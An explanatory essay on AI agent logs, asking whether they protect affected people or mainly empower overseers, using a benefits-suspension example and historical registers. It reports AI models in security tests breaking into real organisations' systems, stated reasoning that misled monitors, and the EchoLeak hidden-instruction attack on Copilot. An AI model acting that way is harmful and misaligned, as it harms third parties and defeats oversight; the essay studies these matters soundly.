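# When AI agent logs empower overseers rather than the people affected

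## What an agent log records and whom it exposes

An agent log is a record of the inputs an AI agent received, the actions it took, the outputs it produced and sometimes the reasons it gave. People and organisations now give agents tasks that involve other people's money, jobs, benefits and personal data, and laws increasingly require someone to keep such a record. Supporters expect logs to protect the weaker party when something goes wrong. Critics answer that records have often served whoever kept them, because they make people "legible", in the political scientist James C. Scott's term, to a distant authority. Much of the disagreement is about what a log contains and who gets to use it.

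An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools with little step-by-step human direction. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as running in a loop, making one decision after another and calling external functions, such as a web browser or a code runner, to carry them out. Agents differ from chatbots in degree, because a chatbot may use tools too, but mainly to answer a particular request. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) likens a language model to a copilot that produces content on request, and an agent to an autopilot that acts on the user's behalf.

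Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, name the parties around an agent. The developer builds all or part of the system. The deployer runs it and serves it to users, and the user gives it instructions. A tool provider maintains an outside service that the agent calls, such as a flight-booking site. One organisation can fill several of these roles.

An overseer is anyone with authority to supervise the agent or the people around it, including a deployer's managers, the developer, a regulator and the police. An affected person is anyone whose interests the agent's action changes, whether or not that person uses the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

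Definitions of an agent log vary in breadth. Dubois and colleagues count any record generated by using an AI system. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, want the log to include every input and output of every component: the developer's standing instructions, the user's prompts, web pages and other outside material, the model's written reasoning, its actions, and metadata such as timestamps. Many logs contain less. A deployer may keep only summaries, or only actions above some threshold of importance.

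Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens so that the deployer can step in. Unlike logging, it needs no stored record. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app that deletes harmful content on the spot, whether or not the app keeps the chats. They report that some cloud companies already offered business customers abuse monitoring without logs. The same automated scanner can run while the agent works or over the stored log afterwards.

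An agent identifier is a label on an agent's output, such as a watermark on an image or a line in the header of a web request, that lets others see that an agent is involved, and sometimes which one. An action identifier is a reference number that ties a single act to its log entry. Someone who knows which agent handled her case still cannot point to the decision she disputes without an action identifier or some other way of finding the entry.

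### A benefits suspension, field by field

Suppose a benefits agency runs an AI agent to check claims against payroll data. The agency is the deployer, a caseworker is the user, and an AI company developed the agent's model. Late on a Friday, the agent suspends a claimant's housing payments. Most of the log fields below have counterparts in real or proposed formats.

| Field | What the entry holds | Whom it exposes |
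|---|---|---|
| Time | Friday 6 March 2026, 16:53 | Caseworker, agency |
| Action identifier | ACT-20931 | Nobody, by itself |
| Caseworker's instruction | "Clear the income flags before the weekend" | Caseworker, agency |
| Files read | Claim form; February payroll record; note of a phone call on 2 March; hospital discharge letter | Claimant, agency |
| Tool call | Suspend payment, claim 7731, effective immediately | Claimant, agency, possibly developer |
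| Policy version | Income rules, version 14 | Agency |
| Agent's stated reason | "February earnings above the limit. No explanation on file." | Claimant, agency, developer |

A reader can compare the time of the suspension with the time of the instruction to see whether anybody could have reviewed the suspension before it took effect, and with the date of the notice letter to see whether the agency warned the claimant first. A few weeks of timestamps also show how fast the caseworker works, which a manager may want to know for reasons unrelated to the claimant.

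The action identifier exposes someone only when somebody uses it to look up the rest of the log. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) includes a sample record with such an identifier. The paper is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, and is not itself a standard. Each event in the sample has its own identifier, a second identifier shared by everything that followed from the same request, and a pointer to the event that prompted it. These links make it possible to reconstruct what happened, but according to the draft they also let an observer follow a user's activity across services.

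The same sample has a field for the user on whose behalf the agent acted, who in the benefits case would be the caseworker. The claimant has no field of her own and would appear, if at all, in the details of the tool call. The audit logs of Copilot, Microsoft's widely used AI assistant for office software, are similar. According to Microsoft's documentation, they record which user interacted with the tool and when, which files it opened, which agent and plugins took part, and whose model ran. The documentation's table of common properties has no field for the person the files are about. An administrator therefore has an obvious place to start when looking for everything a given employee did with the tool, but not when looking for everything the tool did to a given member of the public.

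The instruction exposes the caseworker more than any other field in the log does. He wrote it in a hurry, and its wording encourages the agent to hurry too. It may also expose the agency, if he was working to a target. The log's format determines whether the text is kept. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a set of shared rules for recording agent activity that is still in development, requires the type of operation and the model's provider. It makes message content opt-in and warns that this content probably contains personal data. An agency that kept the defaults would have a record that the agent ran, but not of the instruction it was given.

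*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), another draft with no standing as a standard, proposes a compromise. It replaces the raw input with a hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the text, and recommends a pseudonym or a role in place of the real name of any human operator who overrides the agent. This protects both the claimant and the caseworker from casual readers. But a hash does not reveal the caseworker's words, so the claimant would need the agency to produce the original text, and the hash would then only confirm that the text was genuine.

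The list of files exposes the claimant more than any other part of the entry. Chan and colleagues note that logs may count as personal data when an agent has access to files that identify people, and in this entry a file name alone reveals a stay in hospital. The list also exposes the agency, because someone gave the agent permission to open a discharge letter that has no obvious bearing on an income check.

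The tool call is the action itself, and a reader learns from it that the agency stopped the claimant's payment. If the rules called for a letter of enquiry and the agent suspended payment instead, the fault could lie in the developer's model, the way the agency set up the tools, or the caseworker's wording. A single log entry is rarely enough to tell which. For questions like this, Ezell and colleagues would have investigators also look at documentation of the system and its tools.

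The policy version exposes only the agency. If version 14 treats back pay as a single month's earnings, the mistake is in the rule, and it affects everyone whose claim the agent checked under that version. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log can record tool calls but omit the policy version that allowed them. Without that field, people can easily mistake an error in the rule for an error by the caseworker.

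The last field, the stated reason, repeats a fact about the claimant's earnings and gives the agency's apparent ground for the suspension. It conflicts with another field if the note of the phone call contains her explanation that the February wages included arrears. The agent may have opened the note and overlooked the explanation, which would suggest that the developer was responsible. The stated reason may also have little to do with how the model reached its output. Ezell and colleagues caution that the reasoning a model writes out is not always faithful to the reasoning behind its actions, so the field is weaker evidence of why the agent acted than of what it wrote.

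### Why the deployer holds the log

The deployer initially has custody of the log, meaning physical and legal control of it, because it runs the agent. Every input and output passes through systems the deployer controls, so it can choose whether to store them. No law has to give it custody. Someone who runs a downloaded agent on her own computer would hold her own log for the same reason.

The developer may have a second copy if the agency rents the model over the internet. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default.

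A tool provider sees much less. If an outside company processes the agency's payments, it receives an order to suspend claim 7731, the time of the order and the credentials that came with it, but not the instruction, the hospital letter, the policy version or the stated reason. In the architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, the user, the agent and the outside service each keep separate records, and the service records the request as it received it, regardless of what the agent reports. A payments company's limited record could therefore still contradict an agency's. The proposal offers no protection if all of the parties collude or if the service refuses to record what happened.

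The claimant is not a user in that scheme, so she produces none of these records. Her payment is missing, and she may have a letter. Kolt analyses agents through the economics of delegation, in which whoever hands over a task knows less than whoever performs it. A log narrows that gap for the agency and the caseworker. The claimant delegated nothing, and the log doesn't help her until somebody gives her access to it. Such logs are ordinarily used for other purposes. Microsoft's guide to searching Copilot records, for example, describes an organisation confirming how people use the tool and whether a sensitive file went into a prompt.

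### Why a log is not accountability

The public administration scholar Mark Bovens gives the standard account of what more the claimant would need in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need not be formal penalties, and the forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but can still get people redress. But some consequence must be possible, because in Bovens's view that separates being held to account from merely providing information.

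By this definition, a log is evidence that can help the actor explain its conduct and the forum question it, but only if there is a forum. Bovens makes the same point about transparency in general, noting that open records do not by themselves involve scrutiny by anyone in particular.

Under this model, one entry can also serve several relationships, which the word "accountability" tends to hide. If the claimant appeals, the agency is the actor and a tribunal is the forum. If a manager opens the entry to ask why the caseworker rushed, the caseworker is the actor. The agency might use it against the developer in a dispute over a faulty product, or an investigator might use it to question the claimant about undeclared earnings. The seven fields don't determine which of these happens. Bovens traces the word to a relationship like the last one. In 1085 William I required the property holders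 of England to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed the results in the Domesday Books. Accountability came to mean authorities answering to citizens only much later.

Published work on AI agents has so far covered records of what agents do far more than ways for people to challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. They found that 37 clearly described traces of the agent's activity, while only one clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed. That document was about designing contestable AI in general, not about a running agent. The count is weak evidence of how often real deployments offer a remedy, because a single researcher did the main coding, the sample was chosen for its technical detail, and companies may have appeal routes that they do not publish. It does suggest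 that an affected person reading the public material would usually learn how an agent acts but not where to complain about it.

Four questions separate a log that could help the claimant from one that could not:

1. **Who holds the record?** Here the agency does, with perhaps a temporary copy at the developer and a fragment at the payments company.
2. **Who can read it?** The agency's managers and technical staff can. The claimant can if a law or the agency's own practice lets her, and if she has ACT-20931 or some other means of finding the entry.
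3. **Who can act on it?** A manager can discipline the caseworker, and the agency can rewrite version 14. A tribunal with the power to restore the payments can do so once someone brings it a case.
4. **Whose conduct does it show?** The instruction shows the caseworker's, while the policy version and the files opened show the agency's. About the claimant the entry holds mostly facts of her life, her wages and her time in hospital, and very little that she did.

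## The case that logs protect the people affected

Without a log, the claimant in the housing case could prove little more than that her payments stopped. The agency could say that the agent had applied the rules correctly, or that the caseworker had made the decision himself, and she would have no evidence to dispute either claim. If the agency kept a log, she might still struggle to get it, but a court could order the agency to hand it over.

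For AI agents, the argument comes largely from Chan and colleagues, who in 2024 made the case for "visibility", or information about who uses agents, where, why and how. They argue that agents make this information more necessary because they take people out of the process. An agent can take several consequential actions before anybody notices, and a user without the right expertise may not recognise a malfunction. Somebody who asks a chatbot for advice reads the answer before acting on it, but an agent may act with no human watching, so the log can be the main evidence of what happened.

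Kolt reaches a similar conclusion by considering delegation. Anyone who delegates a task needs a detailed record of misconduct to correct it and prevent it from happening again. Kolt argues that visibility helps people find problems, step in to prevent or limit them, and check whether the measures meant to govern agents work. Agents have an advantage over human workers here because developers can build them to write detailed records automatically, and researchers can run experiments on them that they could not run on people. Kolt calls agents' actions "arguably more transparent and legible" than those of humans, and legibility is a benefit in this account because it applies to the agent.

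### Harms that no single case reveals

The claimant sees only her own suspension. If version 14 of the income rules counts back pay as a single month's earnings, she and everyone else affected may each assume the result is a one-off mistake. Someone who could read the logs of every suspension under version 14 would find the pattern quickly.

Chan and colleagues call an impact diffuse if it is hard to observe and shows up mainly across many cases. Their example is an agent that a company tells to keep finding and hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens CVs, holds interviews, makes the final decision and then analyses how its hires perform. A rejected applicant learns only that she didn't get the job. Any bias could take years to surface and become entrenched in the meantime, and the worst of it might be apparent only to someone comparing many companies.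 A plain-language summary of their paper suggests that people may also have been late to recognise the diffuse effects of social media.

Because of the delay, a log may have to last longer than the agent. If a user shuts down one agent and starts another with the same instructions and memory, an investigator would need to join the two logs to see what both agents did.

Other harms arise only from how agents interact. If several pricing agents settle on high prices together, the conduct of any one of them may look normal. Chan and colleagues point to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which already deals with a similar problem among human traders. It collects identifying information about anyone who trades above a set threshold so that it can add up that person's dealings across accounts and brokers, which an ordinary investor on the other side of those trades could not do.

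Finding a faulty rule in a benefits system takes expertise, time and access to thousands of other people's files, most of which a claimant should not read. The case that logs protect her therefore depends on an overseer with the authority and staff to read those files on her behalf.

Ezell and colleagues work out what that somebody would need, borrowing from the way aviation investigators trace a crash back from the immediate error to the organisation behind it. They sort the causes of an agent incident into system factors, such as training or faulty filters; contextual factors, such as a malicious web page or an ambiguous task; and cognitive errors, their term for visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. (They don't assume that agents think like people.)

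Ezell and colleagues use the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Copilot had failed to filter the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a genuine request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two faults could need different repairs. An investigator would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the model's written reasoning and its outputs to tell them apart, and Microsoft's records of what it changed to judge whether the repair was adequate.

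Public incident databases run by civil society groups can pool cases from many companies, but they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions and hold no logs. Companies hold the logs, but Ezell and colleagues judge that they have poor incentives to share some of what they find. Governments can compel disclosure, pool data across companies and impose penalties, which makes regulators the most promising overseers of the three, although mandatory reporting was only beginning when Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025. They propose that companies store complete logs for an initial period by default, and for longer where an agent does riskier work, such as helping people with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

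An overseer who finds a harm can also use the log to trace it to someone. Chan and colleagues imagine a regulator that receives complaints about an agent running a financial scam. The regulator matches the agent's identifier to a deployer and asks that company to investigate or shut the agent down. The log then links the agent's actions to a particular user's choices.

Tracing matters most to the affected person when it leads to compensation. Kolt notes that developers, deployers and users may share responsibility for a harm, and that any of them might use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. Kolt prefers to assign liability based on who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to remedy it. A log can provide evidence of who could have prevented it. In the housing case, it could show that the agency let the agent suspend payments without anyone's approval, or that the model overlooked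 a note it had opened. A firm that expects such scrutiny may also take more care beforehand.

### How Anthropic found break-ins by its own models

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic discovered from its stored logs that its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The organisations it first reached had been unaware of the break-ins. Anthropic's reports on the episode allow an unusually close check of the argument that logs protect the people affected.

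The break-ins happened during security tests in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left a connection open. The models found real systems and attacked them. In the most serious case, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data.

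Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed the open connection at the time. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start reviewing, two days later, 141,006 stored test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

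By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had detected the activity. A public software registry's security systems did remove a malicious package about an hour after one of the models uploaded it, but the removal did not reveal that an AI company's test had produced the package. Anthropic reported in September that it had notified all affected parties.

This depended on the stored runs. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so its record was at least twelve weeks old when the search began. If Anthropic had deleted the runs after 30 days, its default for customers' data in 2025, that record would have been gone by the end of May.

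Retention was also not enough, because for months nobody read the relevant runs. Anthropic acknowledged in July that real-time monitoring would have helped surface the problem sooner, and that it and its partner could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare, since a random one per cent of the 141,006 runs would have had roughly a 6 per cent chance of including any of the six relevant runs.

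The July search was also incomplete. It relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. Anthropic found that set in August while assembling records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. So the fourth victim learnt of the break-in because Anthropic was preparing records for METR to review, though METR had not yet read any of them.

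Anthropic also used the logs to correct its own account. In July it said that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, as their written reasoning indicated. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on a model's stated beliefs. For the incident that worried it most, researchers had taken the result of each of the model's actions from the log and shown it, alone, to a fresh copy of the same model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of these results probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly identified incoming evidence as real after about 1 per cent of its actions. Researchers could not have run this test from a log that recorded the model's stated reasons but not its inputs.

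The same reasoning could mislead automated monitors. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed this incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. No human staff could read 481 million transcripts, so this is a serious weakness in an argument that depends on capable overseers.

On the whole, though, the episode is good evidence that a record can reveal harm that the victims cannot see, and that whoever holds the record may then tell them. It offers little evidence of how often this happens. Nearly everything public about the incidents comes from Anthropic, which kept the logs, searched them and chose what to release. If a company found the same thing and said nothing, the public would not know about the case. The harms were also discrete break-ins at organisations, which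 are easier to recognise in a transcript than a slightly unfair rule applied to thousands of benefit claims.

### Whose side the overseer is on

The argument relies on overseers to protect the people affected, so it assumes that both want the same thing. This was roughly true in the Anthropic case, at least once the search had begun, because the company and the organisations both had reason to want the intrusions found and stopped. The claimant's interests differ more from her agency's. She would like the agency to discover the mistake in version 14. The agency has all the data it needs to run the comparison, but it has a good reason not to, because it might then owe money to everyone the mistake affected. The employer in the hiring example is in the same position.

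As precedents for visibility, Chan and colleagues cite employers who supervise staff, shareholders who receive audited accounts from managers, and citizens who use government records and freedom of information requests. In each case, the people watching are the ones the others are supposed to work for. The agent that suspended the claimant's payments works for the agency, so these precedents don't quite settle whether logs protect the claimant. Kolt warns that an agent can serve its user faithfully while harming others, for instance by running an online shop that discriminates unfairly on price. Partly for this reason, Kolt wants agents to take account of a wider range of interests, and wants liability alongside visibility. Monitoring identifies problems, Kolt writes, but does not penalise or prevent them. Chan and colleagues concede that even with a comprehensive understanding of what agents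 do, "those harmed by them may not have the power to intervene".

The paper also acknowledges the risk of surveillance. If agents take over much of what people do, information about the agents becomes close to information about their users, and it is easier to collect than information about human activity because so much of it passes through the deployer. Governments or deployers could abuse their access to it. Agents that people run themselves pose a harder problem. Cloud companies could monitor them, but so few companies dominate that market that, in the paper's assessment, monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Banks and websites could instead refuse agents that don't come from certified deployers. Users would then face pressure to choose those deployers, even if they logged excessively.

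Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the damage, including collecting data in proportion to the risk, restricting how much each party can see, and starting with voluntary standards. They don't recommend adopting their measures immediately, and ask for more research on the harms first. They worry mostly about the users of agents, and less about people like the claimant, who never used the agent but whose hospital letter is in its log.

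Ezell and colleagues concede that confidential investigations will probably stay with a small group, such as regulators, who may lack the technical expertise to do them well. They also acknowledge that privacy rules can stop companies from keeping or sharing the logs investigators need, and that uncertainty about liability may discourage companies from documenting incidents fully. They see too few ways to turn private findings into public accountability, and propose partial releases of data or regular reports on trends.

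Anthropic's agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information with it. That access doesn't determine how much of the material the public sees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered a different subject, was published under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted, but readers have to take much of the basis for those conclusions on trust.

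## The case that records serve whoever holds them

Critics of logging AI agents draw on the history of governments keeping records of people, which goes back centuries. The best-known account is Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Scott set out to explain why states so often treat people who move around, such as nomads, vagrants and runaway slaves, as enemies. He came to think that officials wanted to settle these people mainly to make them easier to tax, conscript and keep from rebelling.

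According to Scott, premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, their landholdings or even who they were. Neighbours did know, but in ways that varied from village to village and that no outsider could add up. Rulers got round this by having officials reduce local practices to a few standard categories that could be recorded centrally. Other officials, far away, then acted on the record because it was all they could see. Eventually people had to arrange their lives to fit the categories, because the law recognised nothing else.

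### Land maps and surnames

Scott begins with forests, which early modern European states valued largely by the revenue their timber could yield in a year. That figure left out the leaves villagers fed to their animals, the fruit they ate, and the bark and roots they made into medicine. The officials were right about the timber, but they recorded only the part of the forest that interested the state.

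Land was more difficult. Scott imagines a village where each family may farm certain plots during the main growing season, anyone may graze animals on them after the harvest, and the village redistributes the plots every seven years according to family size. A tax official who asks who owns a particular plot will not get a usable answer. A cadastral map, a survey of land parcels and the people liable for tax on them, provides one by assigning each parcel to an owner.

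Once tax collectors, buyers and courts all rely on the map, they treat the person named on it as the owner. A neighbour who used to graze his goats on the stubble has no entry, so he has nothing to show a judge. The state can give the map's categories the force of law, so a land survey can change who holds the land.

France's tax on doors and windows, introduced in the 1790s, had a similar effect on houses. An assessor could estimate the size of a house from outside by counting its doors and windows. Peasants responded by building homes with as few openings as possible, and Scott reports that this harmed rural health for more than a century.

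A fixed surname makes a person easier to find, just as a parcel number makes a field easier to find. One of Scott's examples is a Welshman who gave a court his name as a string of ancestors, each joined to the next by "ap", meaning "son of". This identified him precisely in his own village but not to the court, which wanted a single permanent name, so he took one from the place where he lived. In 1849, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered people to adopt surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Families could keep their old names at home, but he told officials to reject any petition or deed that did not use the new ones, so people needed the new names to complain to the government.

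Scott considers such records as vital to welfare and freedom as to the plans of a despot, and he credits them with making public health measures and poor relief possible. The disasters he studies, such as Soviet collectivisation and forced villagisation in Tanzania, had other causes too: an overconfident faith in redesigning society on scientific lines, an authoritarian state prepared to use force, and a population too weak to resist. Because he chose his cases from many countries and centuries to illustrate his argument, they are good evidence of how records can come to govern the people in them, but not of how often this happens.

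### The Dutch registers under German occupation

Records can also outlast the purpose and the government for which officials made them. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials used population data to assist major human rights abuses, or tried to expand data systems when such misuse was highly likely. Six relate to the Holocaust, and historians have cited the Dutch case especially often.

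Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850. From 1938 every resident had an individual card, which clerks updated when the person moved or married. That year H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, praised a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and simplify administration and social research. Germany invaded in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to register Jews and Roma separately. According to Seltzer and Anderson, these registers and the related identity cards were important in finding the people the Nazis deported to the death camps.

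They support this by comparing death rates. About 73 per cent of Dutch Jews died, against 40 per cent of Jews in Belgium and 25 per cent in France. Jewish refugees living in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and the best explanation, in their view, is that many refugees had avoided registration.

Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (roughly, "The importance of registering Jews for their destruction"), tested this explanation more widely by comparing 21 countries and territories that Germany occupied or that collaborated with it. If registration had been essential, few Jews should have died where nobody registered them. Denmark fits this, since it had no register and more than 90 per cent of its Jews survived. But in the other three places without registration, the death rate was between 90 and 100 per cent. Overall, places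 with less registration had somewhat higher death rates, though the relationship was not statistically significant.

The killers in eastern Europe had other ways to find people. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Locating the Victims* reports that about three quarters of the six million Jews killed in the Holocaust had lived in Poland, the Baltic states and the Soviet Union, often in mostly Jewish communities that were easy to locate. Local police and residents were also often willing to point Jews out.

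Tammes also compared Dutch municipalities and found that survival rates differed enormously, although all of them carried out the registration. Zeeland, where officials began compiling lists before anyone ordered them to, had the highest survival rate of any province. This seems to be the weaker evidence against the importance of registration, although Tammes treats it as the stronger. Registration could have raised the death toll in every municipality even though it cannot explain the differences between them. Tammes accepts that it probably accounts for part of the high Dutch toll, because most victims either received a summons at their registered address or were there when police came for them.

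His archival work also indicates that the occupiers wanted to look people up in an existing file but could not simply do so. Lentz told them that the cards recorded only whether someone belonged to a Jewish congregation, and that tracing everyone's grandparents through older records would take years. So the occupiers ordered anyone with a Jewish grandparent to come forward and complete a form with 20 questions. Very few refused, partly because many assumed that officials could easily find the information anyway. Clerks then marked the cards of those they classed as Jews, and the registry's ordinary work kept the addresses current.

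The register therefore made a compliant bureaucracy more useful to the people who took control of it, though mass murder could happen without one. The officials who ran such systems did not have to share the killers' aims. In the twentieth-century cases that Seltzer and Anderson examined, career opportunism and professional zeal seemed to explain officials' complicity better than ideology did.

A data system could also cause harm without revealing anyone's name. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US Census Bureau gave the army maps of how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which helped the army remove and intern them. The bureau denied releasing individual records, and Seltzer and Anderson found no definitive evidence that it had.

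### Registers as proof of a claim

The historian Simon Szreter responds to the Dutch case by pointing out that the Nazis also used Europe's railways to transport their victims, yet nobody concludes that railways are too dangerous to build. In *The right of registration*, he argues that poor people need an official record of who they are, and that England's history shows what they can do with one.

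In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, Henry VIII's vicar-general, ordered parishes to register baptisms, marriages and burials. Szreter quotes Cromwell explaining that the registers would prevent disputes about age, descent, inheritance and legitimacy, and would establish who was the king's subject. But Orme (2026), reviewing John Wintrip's *A History of Parish Registers in England and Wales*, writes that Cromwell gave no reason. Orme suspects that he feared Anabaptists and Catholics, and wanted to ensure that everyone used the rites of the Church of England. The two accounts are compatible if Cromwell gave his explanation outside the order. Even if Orme is right about the motive, people later used the registers for purposes that had little to do with religious conformity.

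The most important of these was poor relief. Under statutes of 1598 and 1601, each parish supported its own poor from a local property tax. Parishes argued over who belonged to which, and from 1662 a series of Settlement Laws made this depend on where a person had been born, lived or worked. Local magistrates could settle these disputes cheaply, sometimes on the parish register entry alone. A labourer could benefit from the vicar's entry because the law gave him a claim to relief, the entry helped to prove it, and a nearby magistrate could enforce it. The entry could also count against him if it showed that he belonged to another parish.

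Szreter credits this system with making the English and Welsh the first people in the world to escape deaths from famine, by the second half of the seventeenth century. He says only that the registers were "probably" crucial in persuading ratepayers to keep funding it, and doesn't try to isolate their contribution. He similarly argues that legal title to a home or land, which development economists often recommend giving to poor people, is of limited use to someone who cannot prove she is the person named on it.

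*Registration and Recognition* (Breckenridge and Szreter 2012), a collection of essays by historians, takes the argument well beyond England. One of its cases is the registration of enslaved people in the British Caribbean. Britain abolished the slave trade in 1807, but smuggling continued, so the government required every slave-holding colony to register the people whom owners lawfully held. A central office in London kept copies (Tanner Humanities Center, *From Slaves to Enslaved People*). The registers treated people as property and recorded details such as their height and distinguishing marks. But they also made it harder for an owner to pass off a smuggled captive as someone he already held, and abolitionists used them in the campaign against slavery itself.

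Rulers often weren't eager to make records, which is some evidence against the view that records were so useful to them. Breckenridge argues in *The Global Infrastructure of Biometric Citizenship* (2015) that colonial governments usually had little wish to know their subjects. In Africa they ran cheap administrations that controlled the flow of resources and had few means of learning about the people inland. Governments may be reluctant partly because officially recognising a person makes it harder to deny her a school place or a pension.

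Breckenridge and Szreter distinguish registration that gives people legal recognition from registration for social control, and concentrate on the first. De Vito (2013), in a review of *Registration and Recognition*, objects that the two can't be separated, because a single register can do both, depending on the government and the group it is dealing with. The English and Dutch cases support him. A parish used the same entry to admit one pauper and turn away another, and a Dutch population card was an ordinary administrative document until the occupation.

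### Who prefers to stay off the record

The economist J. Bradford DeLong raised a different objection in *Perhaps Sometimes* (2010), his reply to Scott in Cato Unbound. His example is Anoup, a tenant in sixth-century Egypt. The emperor Justinian could see very little of what went on in the countryside, but this left Anoup in the power of his landlord, Flavius Apion, rather than free. Apion's armed retainers beat tenants who displeased him. Justinian disliked these private forces but could do little about them, because Apion also ran the imperial bureaucracy.

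Landlords in nineteenth-century Bengal saw an advantage in keeping their tenants unregistered. In the mid-1850s British officials, worried about rural riots and looking for revenue, tried to make them register their tenants. The historian C. A. Bayly, in the foreword to Breckenridge and Szreter's collection, describes the response of the *Hindoo Patriot*, a newspaper that took the landlords' side. It complained of the cost and said landlords would not let tenants register voluntarily either, because "registration is not a custom of the country". An unregistered tenant presumably had little except his landlord's word to prove what land he farmed and on what terms.

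Wealthy people may also keep themselves out of records. *One-Eyed State* (2020), a study of property taxation by the political scientist Luis Sánchez-Talanquer, shows powerful landowners keeping their wealth hard for the state to see. An incomplete tax register may therefore reflect the influence of the people missing from it, who can benefit from being left out.

The Indian state of Karnataka, by contrast, made land records easier to obtain. In the early 2000s its Bhoomi project digitised about 20 million of them, and farmers could buy printed copies at computer kiosks for a small fee. Supporters said this freed farmers from the village accountants who had controlled the paper records and could demand bribes for access. But Solomon Benjamin and colleagues, in *Bhoomi* (2007), found that land transactions now involved more bribery and took longer, that control had moved from the villages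 to more distant offices, and that large players in the land market around Bangalore could acquire land more easily. Michael Gurstein, in *Open Data* (2011), cited the case as a warning that open records can help the already powerful most.

Both sides may have been right about part of the system. Getting a copy of an entry is much simpler than changing the entry or defending the land against a developer, so a farmer could find it easier than before to get a copy but harder to do either of the others. It is difficult to say which effect was larger. But the Karnataka case counts against any simple version of the historians' reply, because the poorer landholders were on the record and could read it, and some may still have lost out.

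### What carries over to agent logs

Scott's account of simplification applies almost unchanged to agent logs. The organisation that sets up the log decides what it can contain. In the housing case, the log has a field for the agent's reason but none for the claimant's explanation, which is recorded only if someone wrote it in the note of her phone call. A second caseworker who opens the entry on Monday will read "no explanation on file" and may well act on that without checking the note.

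The analogy weakens after that, because a log entry doesn't have the legal force of a land map. A tribunal can decide that the agent misread the claimant's wages and restore her payments, whereas the villager with the goats had lost the right itself. The claimant also can't adjust her behaviour to suit a log she has never seen, while the caseworker can, and may start to word his instructions for a future reader.

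The risk of reuse may be greater for a log than it was for the Dutch register. The occupiers needed a new form because the existing cards lacked the information they wanted. A log that stores the full text of everything an agent reads could already contain information that nobody has yet thought to look for. The claimant's hospital letter is in the agency's log only because the agent opened it during an income check, but an official who later wanted a list of claimants with health problems could search for it.

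Seltzer and Anderson regard not collecting sensitive information as the ultimate safeguard, though they accept that nobody can always predict which details a future abuser will want. A deployer cannot fully follow both this approach and the proposal by Ezell and colleagues that companies store complete logs by default. The more complete a deployer's log is, the more it matters who might control it in ten years.

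Identifiers carry a related risk. On the San Carlos reservation in Arizona in the 1880s, the US authorities made Native American men wear numbered brass tags that matched entries in a book. An officer investigating deer poaching walked along a line of men and picked out his suspects by looking only at their tags. An action identifier such as ACT-20931 is less dangerous because it is attached to an act rather than a person. The linked identifiers that Kühlewind and Birkholz describe are more like the tags, because they could let an observer follow one user across several services.

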